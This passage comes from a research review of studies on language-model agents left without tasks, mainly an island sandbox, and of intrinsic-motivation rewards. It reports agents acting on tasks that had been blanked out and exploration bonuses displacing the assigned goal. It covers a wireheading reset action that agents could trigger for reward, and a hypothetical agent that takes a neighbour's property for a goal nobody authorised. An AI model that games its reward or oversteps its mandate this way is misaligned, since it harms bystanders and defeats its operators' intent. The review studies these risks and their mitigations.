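Experience clearly helped with the first three tasks, although no agent had been preparing for them. The comparison doesn't show that play is an especially good way to learn, because it had no third group that spent 30 hours on assigned practice. Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the controls.

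To find out which knowledge mattered, Cloos and colleagues edited the notes of three agents and compared the edited and original versions in five one-hour runs of each task. Agent 2 knew how to make blocks by throwing the rock. When the researchers erased every mention of this, it built two towers instead of six, and two is the most that twelve blocks allow. Its results on the other tasks didn't change. This is strong evidence that the skill depended on the agent's notes, at least for Agent 2.

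Agent 1's notes held a trick that the researchers hadn't known was possible. In an early session, a block that it threw straight up during a jump had reached a height of 32.24, when it expected about 26. It guessed that the block had picked up some of its own upward speed. To test this, it threw the same block again, this time while falling. If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, this throw should also have beaten one from the ground. If the block kept the agent's speed, the fall should have held it back. The block reached 16.27, compared with 19.55 for a throw from the ground, so the guess was right. The island's code sets the velocity of a thrown object as

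$$v_{\text{object}} = s\,d + 6\,u + 0.35\,v_{\text{agent}}$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed, $d$ is the direction of the throw, $u$ points straight up and $v_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's own velocity. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had added the last term when it wrote the code, without a request from the researchers. Six of the 13 agents discovered its effect. When the researchers erased the trick from agent 1's notes, the time it took to throw a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. However, it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

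The notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Agent 12 had noted as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and concluded that climbing was not worth pursuing. Other agents regularly jumped onto platforms, but Agent 12 never did in its 30 hours or in the later tests. It had given up on an achievable goal, and had little chance of discovering this because it had advised itself not to try again. This may be partly why it drew so many pictures on the ground.

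### Changing the persona and the model

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents explored because a file described them as curious. They ran five more agents without that file and cut the other instructions down to little more than the locations of the agent's folder and the island's manual. These agents took up roughly the same range of activities as the original 13.

Despite this result, the instructions may have had some effect. With only five runs, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, and their comparison counted which activities each agent had tried, not how long it spent on them. The agents still received the automatic messages to continue. Their memory files also still included a request to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged experiments.

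Changing the model made a much clearer difference. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the curious persona.

| Model | Runs | Episodes of play per run | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 38 | wide range |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 15 | only one agent recorded building a tower |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 22 | no agent recorded a ground pattern |

Only one of these ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files than acting on the island. But each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, and that software could explain some of the gap, since the software around a model greatly changed its score in ARC-AGI-3. The smaller Claude models ran inside Claude Code, as Opus did, but played less than Opus, which suggests that the model matters too.

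### Two towers, then five

The 30-hour runs show what agents do when they never had a task. One of the tests shows an agent that had a task and believed it had finished. This was an inexperienced agent, and its task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. According to the transcript that Cloos and colleagues published, it did the following:

1. It counted twelve blocks and worked out that they were enough for two towers.
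2. It learned by trial and error how to pick up and place blocks, and built both towers. It noted that this was the maximum and that the two blocks left over weren't enough for a third.
3. It said it would explore some interesting things it hadn't tried, such as jumping, throwing and climbing. It jumped, then set out to throw a block and to visit the rock and the ring.
4. It returned to its towers, declared that "the goal is met" and reported that its notes were up to date.
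5. It then set itself what it called a fun challenge, to build a step, climb onto a low plateau and fetch the rock. It succeeded and brought the rock down.
6. While checking the island one last time, it noticed a block that hadn't been there before. It suspected that the rock had made it, and threw the rock hard to find out. Another block appeared.
7. It kept throwing until it had enough blocks for several more towers. The impacts knocked over its first tower, so it rebuilt that one before starting on a third.
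8. It ended up with five towers and announced that it would try for a sixth.

This is probably the clearest recorded case of an agent exploring after its goal seemed finished. The agent was already trying new things in step 3, before its declaration in step 4, but by then it had concluded that two towers were the limit. It said it was exploring because things were interesting, untried or fun, not because they might lead to more blocks. A possible exception is its plan to ask about "respawn" in the island's chat, which could mean that it was looking for a way to get more blocks.

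The goal seemed finished only because the agent had made a mistake. The task had no fixed end, so an agent trying to build as many towers as possible still had a reason to look for more blocks. The agent also used what it found by exploring to continue the task, and it stopped trying other things once it could build again. The case shows that an agent can explore during a lull in an assigned task, but not that it took up a lasting new goal. The agent also had the curious persona, an hour to fill and a setup that discouraged stopping. The evidence is a single transcript that the researchers chose to print, and only one other inexperienced agent built more than two towers.

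### When there is no world to explore

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents almost nothing to act on. They could store and retrieve notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles and ended each one with a message to itself that started the next. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others philosophised about their own nature.

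| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of OpenAI's o3 agents started by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find food. It then invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning signals, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step in its notes and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead it reread its notes about itself and concluded that it could predict the general type of action it would take better than the specific action. An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship remains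 the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session ended.

With only three runs per model, the differences between models are suggestive at best. Szeider also used settings that left little randomness in the models' choice of words, which would tend to make runs of the same model alike, though Grok produced all three patterns even with the least randomness possible. The operator's replies also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

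Opus agents examined themselves in all three of Szeider's runs, but on the island they climbed and built. The two studies used different versions of Opus, so newer training may explain some of the difference. But the settings also differed, and an agent with only a notebook and someone to talk to has few subjects besides itself. Neither set of activities should be treated as the model's true preference.

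Szeider also asked the six models to rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience the agent in each record had. One model could give a record a 1 while another gave it a 9. Play is easier to observe than experience, but this disagreement is a reason to use more than one judge for the island scores too.

### Asking the agent to set its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told their agent to invent tasks, which Cloos and colleagues never did. Voyager's designers had earlier done the same in Minecraft. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, and worked in a folder of files. If no user had given it a task at the start of a run, it had to propose one. It then wrote code to carry out the task and could save notes for later runs.

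The agent solved its own tasks well but chose unadventurous ones. Over several runs it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in models' training text. When the agent failed to record that a task was finished, it often proposed the same one again. Its tasks were most varied when it stored each task together with its actions and the outcome. Agent 12's list of figures on the island served a similar purpose.

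The agent looked around its folder only if its prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but the effect soon wore off because the agent didn't save their advice. These are the researchers' impressions of one small model, without measurements, but they do show that instructing an agent to choose a task doesn't guarantee an interesting choice.

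### Agents that read everything and do nothing

No independent group has yet published a replication of the island study. The closest check is a later, much larger experiment with different models and a much duller world. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed ten models, most of them small or fairly old, in folders of fictional public records. One folder was about a city deciding how to spend part of its budget, and another was about a hospital planning its staffing. The folders contained problems an agent could have worked on, including gaps in the records and reviews awaiting a decision. The experiment used three open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want.", and each run lasted up to 50 turns.

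In 1,800 of these runs, agents opened the records 97% of the time, but only 19% of runs led to a written file or a task that the agent chose for itself. Kozachek and Srivastava classify 80% of the runs as idle, meaning that the agent wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time. Agents in the idle runs still read files, often the same ones repeatedly. When explicitly instructed to write a summary, agents produced something in 86% of runs.

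The models again differed widely. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, never produced anything. The Swiss model Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but in about half of all its runs it wrote only boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32% of runs. In one of those, it read every file once and used the agents' command for finishing to end the run on its ninth turn.

In a nearly empty folder, 16% of runs by the same ten models produced something, compared with 19% of the runs with more material. The difference could easily be chance. Having more material didn't make these agents more productive overall, although it raised the figure for some models and lowered it for others.

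These results don't contradict the island study, since none of the ten models was Opus 4.7 and the agents had neither a persona nor a memory that lasted between runs. But they make it unlikely that every language model will start inventing projects as soon as it is left alone. Some of the idle agents may also have been waiting for instructions. In about a third of the runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

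An agent that keeps busy without a task may be continuing an old one rather than setting a new goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took agents' records from partway through tasks in simulated homes, science experiments and online shops, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". Many agents carried on anyway, some after remarking that the task was missing, because their earlier steps and surroundings were enough for them to continue. On the island, agents had no unfinished task to continue in the first hour. Each agent began every later hour by reading its own notes, and a list of 20 pictures may have been enough to prompt agent 12 to make another.

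## Whether self-set goals show intrinsic motivation

On the island, agent 12 drew a new picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions, although nobody had asked it to. Whether this counts as intrinsic motivation depends partly on the definition. Researchers use the term in at least three ways, and an agent can easily meet one definition but fail another.

### Three meanings

The oldest meaning of intrinsic motivation is doing something for its own sake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the term to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci later defined it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence", a definition quoted in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*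 (2023). *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) repeats Ryan and Deci's example of two students who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other to get a good grade.

The second meaning comes from machine learning. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an agent as intrinsically motivated if its reward depends only on what it observes during its own lifetime. Rewards for novelty and learning progress both qualify. An extrinsic reward is the same for the same event, regardless of what the agent has experienced before. Crafter's reward has features of both, because the designer chose the list of achievements, but the agent is rewarded for placing a table only once per episode.

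The second meaning of intrinsic motivation came from an attempt to give agents the first. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the psychologists' idea of doing something "for its own sake". A reward that reproduces the effects of intrinsic motivation may still leave out part of what psychologists meant by it.

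In the third sense, an agent is intrinsically motivated if it keeps going when nobody rewards it. This criterion is too weak, since an agent that keeps swinging its sword at empty air after the dragon's death also meets it. Psychologists used a stricter test, requiring that the motivation not depend on a learned association with a reward such as food. If an animal works for a signal only because food used to follow it, the animal stops working for the signal once the food stops coming. Animals keep working for the chance to explore without any such association, and Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that evolution made the urge to explore innate.

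A drive can also start outside an agent and continue after its source is gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated learners whose caregivers rewarded them for certain behaviour. This feedback trained an internal model that kept supplying rewards after the caregiver had gone, so the learners did not unlearn the behaviour. They persisted without outside reward, but the internal rewards they followed were copied from the caregiver's approval.

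### Two agents, different verdicts

The table applies the three meanings to an agent that practises whatever it is improving at, and to a language-model agent without a task.

| Meaning | Learning-progress agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| For its own sake | Arguably, for the learning but not for the particular goal | Unclear |
| Reward from its own experience | Yes | No such reward is known |
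| Persists without outside reward | Yes, until progress stops | Some models do, with prompting |

A learning-progress agent stops building bridges once it stops improving at it, and it would drop tables or towers in the same way. It seems fair to say that the agent learns for the sake of learning and has no interest in bridges themselves. Improvement is arguably a separable consequence of building, which would mean that the agent doesn't build for its own sake, but its motivation to learn could still be intrinsic, like that of a person who loves puzzles but puts each one away after solving it.

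The language-model agent is almost the reverse case. On the island, no program calculated a reward, and the model's network didn't change during the run. The network could have learned in training to evaluate its own activities, but Cloos and colleagues didn't look for such a mechanism. Their agents stayed active for 30 hours without outside reward, so they meet the third definition and, as far as anyone knows, fail the second. Researchers who use different definitions could therefore agree about everything these agents did and still disagree about whether to call them intrinsically motivated.

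None of this shows whether an agent enjoys what it does. For people, motivation and enjoyment usually go together, and Ryan and Deci's definition mentions satisfaction. But motivation is what moves an agent to act, whereas enjoyment is a feeling, and an agent may not have feelings. A program computes learning progress by subtracting one error from another, which doesn't show whether it feels pleasure. What agents write about their feelings is also weak evidence. One of Szeider's Gemini agents reported a "sense of accomplishment" early in its run, but Szeider thinks the patterns in these runs probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than genuine self-awareness.

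### Whose goal is an engineered drive?

A critic might say that an agent rewarded for learning progress has no motivation of its own, because a programmer chose that reward to make the agent capable. On this view, the agent is only carrying out the programmer's goal.

Singh and colleagues' work suggests a reply. They separate an agent's reward from the standard by which someone judges its whole life, which they call fitness. They then search for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness:

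$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h_r)]$$

Here $h_r$ is the full history of an agent that learns with reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. Evolution corresponds to the search, and the animal inherits the reward.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a grid of 36 cells with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food in the next step, before the food escaped. The agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time.

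Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized a hungry agent 0.05 at most steps but only 0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. Agents with this reward played with the boxes during the half of their lives without food, so when food appeared they already knew where to go and what to do. They ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

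The second experiment separates the two goals more sharply. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it. The best reward was

$$r = 0.147 \times \text{ate} + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where "ate" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. An action it hadn't taken for 100 steps earned about 0.98, while a worm added only 0.147.

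| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found some before. The agent that ate the most worms was rewarded mostly for taking actions it hadn't taken recently. In a grid without worms, it would keep patrolling the corridors, since any action becomes worth taking again after a long enough break, but this would do nothing for a designer who wanted worms eaten. Sorg, Singh and Lewis also separate the agent's goals from the designer's in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, where they describe design as choosing internal goals for an agent that best serve the designer's own.

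The reason a drive exists can differ from its aim. Human curiosity presumably spread because it helped people's ancestors survive and have children, yet a child who takes a clock apart isn't trying to have descendants. If a drive that came from outside the agent couldn't count as intrinsic motivation, human curiosity couldn't either. A critic can answer that programmers have intentions and evolution doesn't, but this difference doesn't change how the agent works once it has the drive.

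The reply leaves no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference is one of degree. Sex leads to reproductive success more directly than childhood play does, but both only make it more likely, so in a strict sense even a built-in reward for eating is intrinsic. The reply also applies poorly to prompts. An agent reads "You love exploring" as text at the start of a session and can follow it like any other instruction, so the prompt is closer to an assigned task than to a built-in drive.

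### Why a language model might keep busy

Language-model agents raise a further problem, because nobody specified a reward that explains their behaviour on the island. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

The wording of the prompts could explain why the agents kept going. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." An agent trained to follow instructions has an obvious reason to continue after that. Removing the persona made little difference, but the persona-free runs can't show that agents would have continued without the messages. The wording is a poor explanation for what the agents chose to do, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received the same persona and messages as Opus 4.7 and did much less.

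The agents may instead have been imitating human writing about play. Basketball, constellations, a heart-shaped memorial and the familiar story of a curious character alone on an island could all have been in a model's training text. Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This rules out simple copying, but the agents could still have been playing a role, just as an actor playing a scientist can run a real experiment. The persona-free runs show that the model didn't need a file to assign it that role. The differences between models show that training on writing about play isn't enough, since all these models must have been trained on a great deal of it. However, their makers chose different texts and trained the models differently afterwards.

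That later training suggests the third explanation, a habit of finding something to do. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, which replaced task descriptions with "xxxx", shows how strong such a habit can be. The researchers chose 400 moments from partway through tasks and collected ten responses to each from five models. The agents could see their earlier actions and current surroundings, and could ask the user a question instead of acting. The table gives the share of responses in which they acted.

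| Model | Simulated homes | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

For 920 of its 960 actions in the shop, DeepSeek's model wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal wasn't stated but that it must have clicked on grey for a reason, and it bought grey curtains.

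In the simulated homes, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a next step, such as opening a closed safe it had walked up to with a phone in hand. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in only 28.9% of responses and asked for the task in the rest.

Training appears to strengthen the habit. When the researchers trained seven smaller models on recorded tasks, the models' attention, a measure of how heavily a network weighs each word, shifted from the task description towards the current surroundings. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers swapped in a task it didn't suit. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A training method that penalised ignoring the task reduced this kind of error in the model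 the researchers tested, which is further evidence that the habit depends on training.

The study shows that agents without a task continue what they were doing, but it doesn't show that they invent new tasks. An agent in its first hour on the island had nothing to continue. Its situation was closer to those in which GPT-5.6 Sol usually asked what to do, except that nobody on the island could answer.

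The fourth explanation is a standing motive, something inside the model that favours certain activities in many settings, even when the prompts change. The persona-free runs fit this, and so does the gap between Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude models, which ran in the same software. But a trained habit would explain both results equally well, and would also explain why models from different companies behave differently.

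Some observations count against a strong motive. Opus often tried to end its turn, and it tended to fall idle without the hourly resets. The 13 agents took up very different activities although they ran on the same model, so agent 12's preference for drawing can't be a fixed trait of the model. At most, the model has a general motive to try things, and each agent's notes steered it towards particular ones. The messages, ideas from human writing and a trained habit of acting are together enough to explain what the agents did. The agents could also have a standing motive, but no result so far requires one to explain it.

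### Tests that could separate the explanations

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals, so they gave the animals a reason not to explore. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes explored a new space instead of eating, and that rats crossed electrified grids to reach a new space. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of play in language-model agents, so the following designs are proposals.

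One test is to let agents stop without penalty. The island program would no longer send its messages, and it would give agents a command that ends the session and tell them that using it is fine. If the messages had kept agents going, most should now leave early. Continuing wouldn't prove a motive, because most of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents idled to the end of their runs even though they had a command for finishing. Researchers would also need to check whether agents stay longer and do more on an interesting island than on an empty one.

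A test would be more informative if continuing used up a limited resource. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which moving uses 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message uses 1. The instructions don't mention survival as a goal. A similar design could work for play. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions for the hour and knows that it will have to build towers at the end. Each throw for fun might use up 1 action in some runs, 5 in others and 20 in the rest.

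An agent that plays only to fill time should save its actions for building towers. An agent with a motive to play should give up some towers when play takes few actions away from building, and fewer towers when it takes many. If the agent plays the same amount in both cases, it is probably acting from habit or not keeping track of its actions. An agent that never plays could still have a weak motive, because its training to put assigned tasks first might outweigh it.

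Editing the notes could test whether an interest comes from the model or from one agent's history. Researchers could erase agent 12's list of pictures and its false belief that climbing is hopeless, as Cloos and colleagues erased skills from other agents' notes. If edited copies of the agent took up climbing and stopped drawing, that would show that the interest in drawing had depended on the notes.

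To test for imitation, researchers could build a world whose objects have meaningless names and resemble nothing people write about. If agents played less there, that would suggest they had depended on human examples. It wouldn't show that they lacked a motive, because people also gave up sooner on *Little Alchemy* when its elements had names like "Flut". A cleaner comparison would give copies of one model different kinds of later training and put them on the same island. The copies would have read the same texts, so any consistent difference in how much they played must come from the later training. To tell a trained habit from a trained motive, researchers would still need a test such as whether the copies keep playing when they have to give something up to continue.

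## Risks of self-set goals and ways to limit them

An agent that keeps acting after finishing its task can do damage, whether it acts from a motive or only out of habit. An agent may also explore instead of finishing its assigned task. It can find a way to trigger its reward signal without doing anything useful, or choose a goal that goes beyond what anyone authorised it to do.

### When exploring displaces the task

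Designers usually add an exploration reward to help the agent find the dragon, but the reward can also keep it from killing the dragon. The blog post *Goal Hijacking* compares the value of finishing a task with the value of exploring forever. Suppose the agent is standing next to the dragon in an enormous world where every step elsewhere earns a novelty reward of 1, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Killing the dragon pays $R$ and ends the episode. The agent does better to walk away if

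$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} > R$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $R = 1$, exploring forever is worth 10 and killing the dragon is worth 1, so the agent leaves it alive. The novelty reward measures novelty correctly, and the agent keeps exploring because the world has plenty of it.

Killing the dragon is worth less than exploring in this example because the dragon's death ends the episode. If the game continues and the fight takes 50 steps without novelty, killing the dragon and then exploring is worth $0.999^{50} \times (1 + 10) \approx 10.5$, slightly more than exploring alone. A designer can therefore remove the conflict by letting play continue after the dragon dies. The designer could also raise $R$ above 10 or lower $\beta$ below 0.001, though a weight that low may not lead the agent to the dragon at all.

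Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured how much such rewards change what agents do. They mostly chose small grid maps that an agent can learn without an exploration reward, to have ordinary behaviour for comparison. They then added a count bonus, a curiosity bonus for prediction errors, or an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing its actions less predictably. They ran each combination of map and bonus ten times.

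Distraction was clearest on a map of four connected rooms with the goal in a random place. All three bonuses lowered the average reward there, although the researchers had tuned the weight of each bonus for each map. Agents with the entropy bonus spent much of their early training in the room where they started. Agents with the curiosity bonus lingered in the first rooms, seldom found the one with the goal, and saw no more of the map than agents without a bonus.

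On most other maps, the bonuses helped. On a small map with a key and a locked door, agents without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs, and agents with the count bonus learned it in all ten. On a larger version, only agents with some form of count bonus learned it. So displacement is a risk, but on this evidence it isn't the usual result.

### A correction that takes the reward back

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tested a correction called generalized reward matching, which comes from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). The agent receives its exploration reward as usual but has to pay it back later. In the version they used, repayment comes after $k$ steps:

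$$\tilde r^{\,i}_t = r^i_t - \gamma^{-k}\, r^i_{t-k}$$

When the agent receives an exploration reward of 1, the method subtracts $\gamma^{-k}$ from its reward $k$ steps later. Discounting shrinks that penalty to exactly 1, so the two cancel. If the episode ends first, the method cancels any remaining exploration rewards in the last step. Every policy therefore gets a total of zero from exploring, so the policies that were best for the task alone remain best. The agent still gets an early signal that draws it to new places while it learns.

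The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which an agent in training may never find. In the four-room map, the correction helped agents with the entropy and curiosity bonuses and hurt those with the count bonus. In a map where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, agents with the count bonus succeeded in all ten runs without the correction and in seven with it. In the large locked-door map, the correction raised the number of successful runs from four to six. With ten runs each, differences of this size could be due to chance.

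Long episodes are a bigger problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus from random network distillation. When all the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point, because the amount subtracted grows with time to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 becomes a penalty of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked best, but agents still scored less than those with the uncorrected bonus. When the bonus was instead phased out over the first half of training, agents did well until it was nearly gone, and then their scores fell and never recovered.

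Forbes and colleagues' method changes the bonus only where it would alter which action looks best for the task. A version that phases this change in gradually beat the uncorrected bonus ($p = 0.038$). The method depends on the agent's estimates of how good each action is, which are poor early in training.

All these corrections have a drawback once the dragon is dead. They are meant to leave the best policies for the task unchanged. But when the task gives no more reward, every policy is equally good for it, so a correction that works as intended must leave the agent indifferent between exploring and standing still. A designer who wants the agent to explore after that has to switch the correction off or give the agent a separate reward for the time after success.

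### Rewards from needs that grow back

One candidate for that separate reward is a need, such as hunger, that grows over time and that the agent can relieve. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the theory for animals. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities $h_i$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal value $h_i^*$. The drive $D$ measures how far the animal is from the ideal, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

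$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ set the shape of the drive. With $n = 2$, $m = 1$ and an ideal hunger of 0, a meal that lowers hunger from 0.8 to 0.5 gives a reward of $0.64 - 0.25 = 0.39$. Lowering hunger from 0.5 to 0.2 with the same meal gives only 0.21, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that if later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the animal closest to its ideal state over time. The result doesn't hold without this discounting, because every rise in hunger then cancels against a later fall, and total reward depends only on how hungry the animal is at the start and at the end.

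The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a warning signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

Needs such as hunger are an attractive source of new goals for an agent that has achieved its original one. Hunger returns after every meal, so the agent always has a reason to do something. Needs also seem safe, since an agent that isn't hungry gains nothing from a large stockpile of food.

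### Satisfied without solving anything

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a need reward is as safe as it looks. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. At every step a need changed according to

$$h_{t+1} = \text{clip}(h_t + g - s\,e_t,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

$g$ is the growth per step, and $e_t$ is 1 if the agent has just taken an action that relieves the need and 0 otherwise. The relief $s$ is 0.1 for a new view and 1 for picking something up or opening a door. "Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The reward is again the fall in drive, $D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$. The agent also received a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal behind a locked door.

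No policy can earn more than 0.75 from the needs in one episode. The proof is short. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

because everything in between cancels. The final drive $D_T$ can't be negative, so the total is at most the starting drive, $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. With discounting, the limit still holds. Each later drive $D_t$ is subtracted in one step and added back in the next, when rewards count for slightly less, so what remains of it can only lower the total.

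Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Triggering one's own reward this way is called wireheading. The limit still holds, because zero is an ordinary value for a need. Using the reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.75, and after that the agent can regain only the reward it loses as its needs grow.

The agent should therefore press the reset, then go to the goal. Metoyer checked this by replaying good routes in 200 versions of the map. With the reset available, the best route tested in each version earned at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could earn without reaching the goal. These routes used the reset once or twice and still solved the task.

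The trained agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second map, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Since solving the task earned the most reward, the failure came from the learning, not the objective.

The agents chose among their seven actions almost at random until the end of training, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would, so it would be too simple to say that they became addicted to it. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes. Nearly all of them reached the goal at least once during training, but few learned to reach it again.

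Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that a random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 without any skill. The frequent small rewards then outweigh the rare reward for the goal. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum from their needs, which fits this account.

Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried it.

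| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task (of 20) | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a reset penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the map, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty that worked was above that threshold. Agents still learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than without a reset action. A designer also has to know about the shortcut before penalizing it.

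The reset made the need reward worse than having none, since agents with only the goal reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs in the same setting. Without a reset, agents with the need reward solved it in all 20. Agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast, so the benefit came from rewarding agents once for the key and once for the door, rather than from needs growing back. A simple novelty bonus worked better than the need for new views alone.

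In the same map, fast-growing needs also led agents to drop and pick up the key over and over, even without a reset. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This strategy was poor because the other two needs stayed high. No run in the second map ended in it. These results come from small maps and a single learning algorithm, but they show that limiting how much an agent can gain from a shortcut doesn't prevent the shortcut from ruining its training.

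### Goals that nobody authorised

An agent can also cause trouble after it has completed its task, even if its rewards work as intended. For example, several people might share a Minecraft world, and one of them might send an agent to kill the dragon. After killing it, the agent might decide to build a cathedral and take the stone from a neighbour's wall. The original instruction didn't forbid this because the person who gave it didn't anticipate the new goal.

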